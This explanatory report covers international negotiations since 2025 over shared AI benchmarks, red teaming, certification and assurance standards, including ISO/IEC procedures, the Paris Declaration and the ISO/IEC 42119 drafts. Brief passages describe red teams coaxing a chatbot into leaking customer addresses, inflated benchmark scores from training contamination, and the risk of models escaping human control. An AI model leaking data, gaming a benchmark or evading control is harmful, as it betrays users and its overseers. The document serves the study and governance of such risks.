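# Open benchmarks and shared assurance frameworks in international AI standards negotiations since 2025

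## What are AI benchmarks and assurance, and who negotiates standards for them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. AI assurance is the process of producing evidence that justifies trust in a claim about an AI system, for instance that it answers correctly or keeps private data private. Developers often test their own systems and choose their own settings and reporting formats, so a buyer or regulator in another country may not know whether two scores are comparable. Since 2025, standards bodies, government AI institutes, summits and industry groups have tried to agree on common testing methods and on terms under which one country or company could rely on another's results.

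The negotiators take much of their vocabulary from older industries, where a laboratory tests a product such as a cable or a kettle and a certificate accompanies it. This vocabulary fits AI only roughly.

### From a test score to a certificate

Suppose a retailer wants to buy a chatbot that handles complaints and refunds. The vendor reports a benchmark score of 87%, meaning the chatbot answered 870 of 1,000 customer questions correctly. An evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring for every system, so the retailer can compare this chatbot's 87% with a rival's 81%. A benchmark is open if anyone may inspect and use its method and some or all of its tasks and code.

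Openness lets the retailer rerun the test, but published questions can end up in the chatbot's training data and inflate its score, a problem that testers call contamination. Another concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A thousand clearly worded questions about delivery times may reveal little about how the chatbot will treat an angry customer who switches languages halfway through. The same chatbot may also do much better with a longer prompt or with access to the order database. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can really do.

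The benchmark covers only the questions its writers thought to include, so the retailer also commissions red teaming, in which people or other models search for inputs that make the system fail. A red team independent of both the vendor and the retailer is a third-party evaluator. Suppose the team tries 400 ways of getting the chatbot to reveal another customer's address or promise a refund the shop does not owe, and nine work. Because the testers were looking for failures, that rate does not estimate how often ordinary customers will encounter one, and a better team might have found thirty. Red-teaming reports are therefore hard to compare across systems, but this one describes nine real faults that the 87% benchmark score did not show.

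An independent body can use such evidence to certify the chatbot, which means stating in writing that it meets specified requirements. These might be a score of at least 85% on a named benchmark and no leak of personal data under a named red-teaming procedure. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, the wider term for checking and stating that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A vendor that checks its own chatbot and declares the result is also doing conformity assessment, but not certification. The chatbot in this example clears the benchmark threshold, but it fails if any of the nine attacks exposed an address, so the certifier needs both the score and the report. The certifier also needs thresholds that were fixed in advance, and for AI systems these usually don't exist.

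If the retailer has never heard of the certifier, it can look for accreditation, which is an authority's formal confirmation that a testing or certification body is competent to do its work. In Britain that authority is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The accreditor assesses whether the certifier can carry out the procedure properly, rather than assessing the chatbot itself, so it has little to assess until somebody has written a procedure down. Accreditation also makes it easier for countries to agree on mutual recognition, under which they accept each other's test results or certificates and the vendor does not have to repeat the process in each country.

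This chain passes on errors as easily as trust. If the 1,000 questions had leaked into the training data and the procedure didn't require the certifier to check for leaks, a competent certifier would still certify an inflated score, and the accreditor would find nothing wrong.

### What an "AI standard" may prescribe

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), defines standards as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. This definition covers very different kinds of documents, and much of the confusion in debates about AI testing comes from mixing them up.

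Some standards prescribe a test. A standard for measuring how steel behaves when pulled apart specifies the shape of the sample and the speed of the pull, so two laboratories that follow it should get nearly the same result. An equivalent standard for a chatbot would fix the questions, the settings and the scoring rule.

Other standards prescribe how to design or report tests but let the tester choose the tasks. One example is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which ISO listed in June 2026 as an early-stage project. It covers how to assess text chatbots built on generative AI, using methods that include red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. Two firms could follow such guidance and still get different scores for the same chatbot because they chose different questions.

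ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to neither group because it is a management system standard, which prescribes how an organisation runs its AI work. According to ICC, an organisation that adopts it has to show that it can evaluate and mitigate risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and independent auditors can verify this. An auditor at the chatbot vendor would check who is responsible for the product's risks and whether anyone has assessed its impact, but would not need to ask the chatbot any questions. The vendor can therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a chatbot that does badly on the benchmark. Buyers can easily mistake "certified to the international AI standard" for a statement about how the system behaves.

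### The formal standards bodies

Negotiation over shared testing takes place through formal standards bodies, technical cooperation between government AI institutes, and political declarations. The standards bodies have the oldest rules and require the most documentation.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in April 2018. Its members are countries, each represented by a national body such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for Britain or SAC for China. By September 2025, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating members, which must vote, and 26 observing members, which may comment and attend. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. Each participating member has one vote.

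National bodies also appoint the experts who draft the standards, and these experts act in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, among them. Liaisons at their level may propose projects and send experts to the drafting groups, but they cannot vote on the result.

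The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Its members are states, but companies and universities also take part. Its technical standards are called Recommendations, and one of them, ITU-T F.748.44, covers benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that run products such as chatbots. The ITU seeks its members' agreement before approving a Recommendation, and compliance is voluntary.

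In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, develop AI standards through their joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies vote there too, with more weight for the larger countries. A European Standard, which has the letters EN in front of its number, is mandatory for CEN's members, as ISO notes in its glossary. The national bodies must adopt it as a national standard, but companies don't have to follow it. The European track is unusual in its link to legislation. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the high-risk provisions of the EU AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard and gives companies that follow it a presumption of legal compliance.

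Outside that arrangement, ISO and ITU standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. The retailer, for example, could require ISO/IEC 42001 in its purchasing terms. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are also expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where they are suitable. This is one reason governments care about the wording of voluntary standards.

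### Institutes and declarations

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. A year later, ten founding members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its participants are government scientists and officials who run evaluations themselves, and the institutes make decisions by agreement. The Network is not based on a treaty, and members don't have to accept each other's findings. It can therefore move much faster than a standards committee, but what it agrees on does not have the status of a standard.

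Diplomats negotiate political declarations at summits, the G7 and the United Nations, and each government then decides whether to endorse the text. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the best-known early case. These declarations are not legally binding, but they can prompt work in the other tracks. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, called on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable AI standards. Ten months later the ITU, ISO and IEC, with partners, launched a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports and presented it as their response, according to Digital Watch's record of the launch, *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). The searchable database is a modest result, but it makes it easier to find where standards overlap.

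### How an ISO/IEC project becomes a standard

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations, sets out the procedure. This edition has applied since 5 October 2026, the date ISO (2026) announced to its committees in May. Earlier ballots ran under the previous edition. An optional preliminary stage lets a committee explore an idea for up to 24 months. After that, the steps are as follows.

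| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What the project needs to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, committee or liaison organisation proposes a project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the participating members voting; at least five of those in favour must name experts |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | None fixed | Consensus in the group |
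| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two conditions as at enquiry |
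| Publication | The central offices correct errors and publish | Within 6 weeks | Nothing further |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the approval vote. The requirement for experts from at least five countries applies to committees with 17 or more participating members, including SC 42.

The Directives define "consensus" as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from an important part of the interests concerned, after a genuine attempt to reconcile the arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition and must try in good faith to resolve it, but may proceed even if the objection remains. The objectors can appeal.

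At the enquiry and approval votes, a draft needs at least two-thirds of votes in favour and no more than one-quarter against, and votes from outside the committee's participating members can decide whether it meets the second condition. Suppose 40 participating members of SC 42 vote on a draft, 28 for and 12 against. The 70% in favour satisfies the two-thirds rule, but the draft fails because 30% are against. If 12 observers or countries outside the committee also vote in favour, the 12 negative votes make up only about 23% of the 52 cast, and the draft passes. Abstentions are not counted, and neither are negative votes without technical comments, so a government that opposes a project for other reasons has to find a technical one for its vote to count.

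The default periods for votes and comments add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer comments. Under the 2026 rules, a project is automatically cancelled if it fails to reach the approval stage within 36 months, although it may get one extension of up to 12 months. The limit excludes time that laboratories spend running a draft test to see whether their results agree, which is a sensible exception for measurement standards.

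Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said at the July 2025 launch that the typical standards cycle is "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". ICC concedes that standards-setting is often slower than the technology, but argues that the time is spent gathering contributions from many parties and building agreement among them, and that standards can still arrive sooner than regulation. Both are probably right, Gill about fixed tests and ICC about guidance on testing. After three years, a fixed list of chatbot questions may be too easy or widely leaked. Guidance on how to choose questions and report results should age more slowly, so committees have good reason to prefer writing it.

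The type of document a committee publishes also affects how much approval it needs and what it may contain. An International Standard has gone through the full procedure. A committee can choose a Technical Specification (TS) when the subject is still developing, or when a draft standard fails its vote. A TS may contain requirements, but it needs only an eight-week ballot and approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. Competing specifications with different technical solutions can coexist as long as none conflicts with an International Standard. A Technical Report (TR) needs only a simple majority, but the Directives forbid it to contain requirements or recommendations, so a certifier could not certify the chatbot against one. The planned guidance on assessing chatbots, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, is a Technical Specification. ISO publishes these for immediate use and to collect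 feedback, and they may later become International Standards.

### The position at the start of 2025

In January 2025 the chatbot vendor could already have hired auditors to check its AI management against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, but no ISO or IEC standard set a test that the chatbot itself could pass or fail. SC 42 had a joint group on AI testing with the software engineering committee, led by British convenors, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) in November 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that, at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, SC 42 also backed a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, was still months from publication. CEN and CENELEC had been working on the Commission's request since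 2023 but had not yet produced a harmonised AI standard, and the Network was two months old. The institutes that tested advanced models still had little to do with the committees that wrote standards. Closer collaboration between the two communities was a theme on the second day of the first global summit of the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held in London in March 2025, according to the Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025).

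## What have governments and international bodies promised about shared evaluation?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, governments and international organisations issued several public statements relevant to how countries might test AI systems together. None is legally binding. The earlier statements drew wide participation but contain little about testing. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is much more specific, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

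### Seoul and New Delhi

ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025, at a two-day summit on AI standards in South Korea. No government signed it. The three organisations made four commitments, which ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists. In plainer words, they are to:

1. take account of how AI systems interact with people and society when writing standards;
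2. understand better how standards and human rights affect each other;
3. build a wider community of people who write and use AI standards;
4. work with governments and companies on training and other capacity-building.

None of the four mentions tests, benchmarks or certificates. The full text in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) mentions conformity assessment only in the preamble, where the organisations say it reinforces standards and so helps build trust.

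The commitment on people and society could still change how committees write tests. The organisations' stated reason for it is that an AI system's benefits and impact depend on where people use it and how they interact with it. A committee that applied this reasoning to the retailer's chatbot would want to test it with angry customers. The three organisations write the standards, so they can act on the commitment without waiting for governments, but they set no deadline and named no project.

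Testing came up more directly at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) records a panel there on 20 February 2026, in which standards officials, company representatives and a Singaporean policymaker discussed what AI standards should cover. The policymaker, Lee Wan Sie, ranked testing as her first priority for standardisation, ahead of disclosure and incident reporting. Rebecca Weiss, who directs MLCommons, described a benchmark as a set of risk categories, a dataset and an evaluator that scores the answers. In her view, the hard part is estimating how uncertain the result is under stated assumptions.

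The panel repeatedly discussed what counts as "good enough". Weiss argued that no single group should decide this alone, and the speakers accepted that different industries would tolerate different levels of risk. That makes a universal pass mark unlikely. A bank and a clothes shop could reasonably set different thresholds on the same chatbot benchmark, so a certificate would have to state which threshold the certifier applied.

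Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, expected standards for processes to outlast specific evaluations. Lee hoped to bring testing methods into ISO within a year. Starting a project in that time is realistic, but finishing an International Standard that quickly is unlikely under ISO's procedure. Speakers at such a panel don't bind their employers or governments, so the panel is useful mostly for showing that developers and officials described the problem in similar terms.

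### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 has taken a more practical step by setting up a reporting framework, although this collects descriptions of tests rather than running any. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD to build the framework for organisations to explain publicly how they apply the code. The framework opened in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026).

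The OECD launched a revised version, known as HAIP 2.0, in late May 2026. Organisations answer questions under seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- reporting openly on their systems;
- internal governance and handling incidents;
- showing where content came from and whether AI made it;
- research and investment;
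- advancing human and global interests.

Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a written description, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice and readers can see how each one carries it out. The revision also simplifies the form for smaller companies and takes account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues counted 31 reports between June and September 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the OECD had opened the framework to a broader range of organisations, including companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so the increase doesn't show that more developers of the most advanced models are reporting. Participation is also voluntary, so the reports probably overrepresent organisations that are comfortable describing their practices.

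A common questionnaire makes descriptions of tests easier to compare, but it doesn't standardise the tests. Suppose two chatbot vendors both tick a box saying they red-team their products before release. One writes that an outside team made 400 attempts to extract personal data, and the other writes that its own engineers spent an afternoon on it. This contrast is useful to a buyer, who would probably trust the first vendor more. But the buyer still wouldn't know which chatbot leaks more personal data, because nobody has run the same attacks on both. The first vendor's product might be worse even though its testing programme is better.

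The questionnaire is still useful preparation for a common test. If most companies describe a similar procedure, a standards committee can start from it. If they describe completely different activities in answer to the same question, it is better for the committee to find out before drafting than at the enquiry vote.

G7 leaders adopted nine declarations when they met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), although HAIP 2.0 had launched less than a month earlier. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI were among the summit's guests, and the AI discussions concentrated on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

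On child safety, the leaders at Évian called for a move from separate national rules towards a harmonised framework, and for AI systems that suit the user's age, such as a chatbot that adapts its language when talking to a child. To enforce this across several countries, regulators would eventually need an agreed way to check how a chatbot behaves with a ten-year-old. This would be a narrow and fairly tractable subject for a shared benchmark, but the leaders did not go beyond the principle.

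### Geneva and "minimum viable interoperability"

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The United States took part at working level. The meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs. Governments signed no declaration and took on no new testing obligations.

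Several speakers asked for shared evaluation in fairly concrete terms during a United Nations discussion on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, recorded in an automatic transcript titled *Thematic discussion 3*. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had called the day before for common baselines for frontier systems (the most advanced AI models) and common methods to verify them. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, suggested linking national regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI applications under a regulator's supervision, so that countries could run joint pilots and share the evidence.

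The most detailed proposal came from Costa Rica, whose representative co-chaired the session with Finlay. She argued that the world already had enough AI principles and now needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Her starting point was what she called "minimal viable interoperability" (later commentators write "minimum"), meaning the least that countries must have in common for evidence from one to be usable in another. Before the next UN dialogue, in 2027, she wanted governments to make progress on:

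- shared terminology;
- comparable ways of classifying risks;
- consistent documentation;
- incident reports that different countries can exchange;
- methods for evaluating AI in several languages.

Alongside these, governments would build "pathways" towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification. She gave no date for reaching it.

She argued for the proposal partly by pointing to who controls the evidence. In 2025, she said, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China 35, against 13 from the rest of the world. The countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks testers measure, which benchmarks others accept and which languages the tests cover. Models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data, so an English benchmark can falsely reassure a Costa Rican ministry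 about a system that people will use in Spanish or a Creole language.

Two other speakers had already tried to match one set of rules to another, and they formed rather different impressions. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, reported that Japan was comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), working in particular with Singapore. They had found some gaps and many more similarities. He said most of the gaps came from social or cultural differences.

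Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, was less encouraged. His company had tried to build an AI model that would map regulations and standards onto one another, and had expected this to be easy. But ISO's documents, as he read them, use "transparency" to mean that a model should be explainable, while the EU AI Act also requires a company to produce evidence such as system logs. Ahmed concluded that a shared vocabulary would not be enough and that somebody would have to match individual requirements, two or three levels further down.

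Both accounts are plausible. Documents on AI governance are most alike in their broad aims and least alike in the particular files an auditor would ask for. Japan's comparison seems to have been of broad aims. Shared terminology, the first item on Costa Rica's list, may be quick to agree on but may settle less than its position suggests.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank, presents the Costa Rican proposal as an achievable start because its measures are technical and not openly political. It adds that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China and will help other countries most. But its list of the proposed measures omits mutual recognition, which requires the most from governments. The remaining measures also involve politics. For example, aligning classification tables will not settle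 a disagreement between two governments about whether a system for predicting crime is high-risk.

It is also unclear who would carry the work forward. The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Participants in a policy forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the UN's current mandate allows for only that one further meeting. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Many governments would have little use for a common test if they had no computers or staff to run it.

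### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also called the Paris Call. It contains the fullest set of promises on shared evaluation of any of these texts, and, unusually, companies signed it alongside governments.

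Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, has the longest list of government signers. The nine governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

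The list of signatories has changed slightly. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments and omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. It describes the declaration as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which probably explains the governments added since, but not the removal of Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, with "verification" among the areas needing urgent results in the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian one.

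The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, though his government did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore made promises about testing that their own government has not. If a framework covered only the signers, buyers could not use it to compare, for example, a model from OpenAI with one from Google or a Chinese laboratory.

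#### What the signers promise, and how firmly

The signers commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards, evaluation tools and methods would support it, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" so that others can compare them, and to create a shared repository that the public can use.

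These are the firm parts, because the signers use verbs such as "commit" and "agree". An outsider could later check whether the framework, publication format and repository exist.

The declaration is much less definite about the contents of the repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. The signers would keep their promise even if the repository held only a few summaries and no benchmark that anyone could run. The retailer could then read that a chatbot had done well but couldn't repeat the test.

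The word "non-sensitive" may matter even more, because the declaration doesn't define it and each signer can presumably decide what to hold back. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But the common framework is supposed to concentrate on subjects that include weapons and cyberattacks, where signers will most often have grounds for secrecy. The published findings could therefore be most complete for the risks that worry the signers least. Signers could get around this by publishing the method and an overall result while withholding the tasks, which the declaration allows but doesn't require.

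The commitment on outside testing has more conditions. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders test its models could probably continue unchanged, and one that allows very little access could argue that more would be inappropriate. In a post that day, Macron described the outcome more boldly, saying everyone present had committed to better "independent and public" evaluation of the most advanced models.

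All signers also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This might be demanding in a country with detailed rules, but a company has nothing to comply with where the authorities have recognised no standard. Two countries could also recognise different standards, and the declaration includes no procedure for accepting one another's results.

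On some other matters, the signers only "recognize" or "acknowledge" a point. They recognize that the Network of government AI institutes can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, but do not give it a task or a budget. Developers recognize the importance of rigorous internal red teaming. They acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from models with public weights, but make no specific promise to test for it.

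#### What is missing

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. This is a substantial gap for evaluation, because signers using a common framework might all measure how well their models can help a hacker, and report the results on the same scale, without having agreed on the score at which a company should delay a release. The developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, but the declaration doesn't tie a shutdown to any test result.

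A defender of the declaration could reply that shared measurement usually has to come before shared limits, because governments that cannot yet compare two results have little basis for agreeing on a maximum. That seems right, but it makes the practical arrangements more important, and the declaration says little about them. It names no secretariat, deadline, host for the repository or body to choose the publication format, and it sets no penalty for a signer that publishes nothing.

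The signers also have to decide which existing work to build on. They list the Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, the Évian meeting, a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The call is probably the 21 September appeal for stronger human oversight. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders of more than twenty countries made that appeal and that France did not sign it. The Hiroshima framework is the obvious candidate for a publication format because companies already use it, but the signers would have to add test results.

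By early December 2026, less than four weeks after the signing, no repository or standard format appeared to be public. It is too early to call that a failure, but the only visible change so far is an increase in signatures.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported this ambition on the evening of the Paris meeting, and three weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

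The compact is a proposal dated 30 November 2026 and has no signers. "Independent checks" could mean anything from an auditor reading a company's documents to a laboratory running its own attacks on a model. The G20's main attraction is that its members include both the United States and China. Any text that both can accept may well be vaguer than the Paris Declaration, and Britain will have to decide how much detail on testing to give up for their signatures.

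| Text or meeting | Date | Signers | Promise on evaluation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement | 2 December 2025 | ISO, IEC and ITU | No specific promise on testing; attention to AI's social context in standards | No deadline or named project |
| India AI Impact Summit, standards panel | 20 February 2026 | None; a discussion | Speakers favoured common testing methods | Singapore's official hoped to bring testing methods into ISO within a year |
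| Hiroshima reporting framework 2.0 | Late May 2026 | Voluntary; 31 reports from June to September | Public answers to common questions, including on risk evaluation | Reports received by 15 January 2027 will inform an OECD analysis |
| G7 at Évian | 15–17 June 2026 | G7 leaders | Harmonised approach to child safety; no common test | Hiroshima reporting continues separately |
| UN Global Dialogue | 6–7 July 2026 | None; co-chairs' summary | Costa Rica proposed multilingual evaluation methods and steps towards mutual recognition | Second dialogue in New York, May 2027 |
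| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Common framework, standard format for non-sensitive findings, public repository | Open to new signers; no secretariat or deadline |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November 2026 | None yet | Independent checks, not yet defined | British presidency of the G20, 2027 |

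## What do the written international standards on AI testing require?

The signers of the Paris Declaration want common technical standards for evaluation, and they could build on existing work. ISO and IEC are writing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, along with companion documents on benchmarking and on language systems. The ITU has a growing set of Recommendations on testing foundation models. The ISO/IEC texts, most of them still drafts, cover how to plan, carry out and document a test, but the tester largely chooses the questions and the pass mark. The ITU's texts go further and also specify which abilities a benchmark should cover, but they are still far from providing a common test.

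| Document | Subject | Type | Newest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing across an AI system's life | Technical Specification | Published 3 November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Technical Specification | Second draft registered for approval, 6 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Technical Specification | New project, 15 April 2025 |
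| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Text systems that use generative AI | Technical Specification | Working group draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Benchmarking of quality characteristics | Technical Report | In publication, March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | International Standard | Draft out for comment, September to November 2026 |
| ITU-T F.748.44 | Benchmark for foundation models | Recommendation | In force; approved 16 March 2025 |
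| ITU-T F.748.77 | General assessment of foundation models | Recommendation | In force; approved 14 December 2025 |
| ITU-T F.ACAIA-B | Benchmark for AI agents | Draft Recommendation | Under study since May 2026 |

### Part 2: choosing tests by risk

ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, which SC 42 developed jointly with the software engineering committee, SC 7. Part 2 applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older family of software testing standards, to AI.

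The method is risk-based testing. A team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each failure would be, ranks the risks by combining the two estimates, and chooses a response to each. For the retailer's chatbot, the team might rank "reveals another customer's address" highest and "uses an outdated greeting" lowest. It could respond to the first by searching the training data for addresses, attacking the finished chatbot and reviewing the code that connects it to the order database.

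Part 2 adds two levels of testing specific to AI, on data and on models, to the four that software testers already use. In their usual order, the six are:

1. unit testing, of small pieces of code;
2. data quality testing, of the data behind the model;
3. model testing, of the model by itself;
4. integration testing, of whether the components work together;
5. system testing, of the whole product;
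6. acceptance testing, of whether the product suits its users.

A fault can appear at one level and not at another. The chatbot's model may refuse every request for an address when testers try it alone, while the finished product leaks addresses because the order database sends it too many records. A benchmark score for the model would not reveal this fault. Part 2 also calls it essential to repeat the model tests periodically after launch, since the model's behaviour can change in use.

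In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Part 2's basic requirements are that testers follow the 29119 process standard, document their work according to its companion documentation standard, and choose an appropriate treatment for the risks that testing can address. An auditor could check all this from the vendor's files without learning whether the chatbot is safe. Part 2 also allows that the best response to a risk may involve no testing. The team can instead accept the risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan.

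Part 2 defines test data as separate from training data, so public benchmark questions that have leaked into a chatbot's training no longer qualify. But an outside tester can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data and would usually have to trust the vendor's claim that the two are separate.

### Part 3: verification and validation

Part 3 has been harder to get approved. ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft to the vote from 18 July to 12 September 2025, and the text went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second draft for approval in February 2026.

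Verification means confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a particular use. The retailer's chatbot might pass verification because it answers within two seconds, as the contract requires, but fail validation because angry customers cannot use it to get a refund.

The draft covers three ways of analysing a system. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property always holds. A programmer may be able to prove that the refund code never pays out more than the purchase price. Proving that a language model will never insult a customer is far harder, partly because someone would first have to define an insult. Simulation puts the system in an artificial environment, and the draft discusses it mainly for physical machines such as self-driving cars. Evaluation includes statistical analysis, benchmarking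 and checks on whether people can understand why a system gave an answer. The draft treats evaluation as a complement to testing, not a kind of testing. People who test AI models usually use the term more broadly.

The most mathematical material is in an annex on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 480 are correct, and 400 answers with 60% confidence, of which 240 are correct. Only 80% of the first group are correct, so the chatbot's confidence in them is 10 points too high, while its confidence in the second group is accurate. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. A retailer could use this figure to decide when the chatbot should pass a question to a human.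 Part 3 offers such measures for use where they fit and does not prescribe one approach for every system.

### Part 7: red teaming

ISO/IEC (2025) registered part 7 as a new project on 15 April 2025. Its scope is guidance on red teaming for any type of AI system, from chatbots to the image recognition in a car. It is meant to cover:

- terminology;
- choosing risks, objectives and routes of attack;
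- planning and running the exercise;
- recording and reporting what the team finds;
- fitting red teaming into the system's life cycle.

The reporting procedures may be the most useful part. Two red teams will never try exactly the same attacks, but they could record how many attempts they made, how much access they had and what they counted as a success. If one team found nine faults and another found thirty, a buyer could then at least see why.

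### What ISO means by a benchmark

ISO/IEC's final draft of TR 42106 defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". In the retailer's case, that would be the target score of 85%, but most AI developers would call the 1,000 questions the benchmark. The drafters found 76 entries for "benchmarking" in ISO's terminology database and reduced them to 14 definitions, so the confusion extends beyond AI. A contract that refers to "the benchmark" should probably state whether it means the questions or the target.

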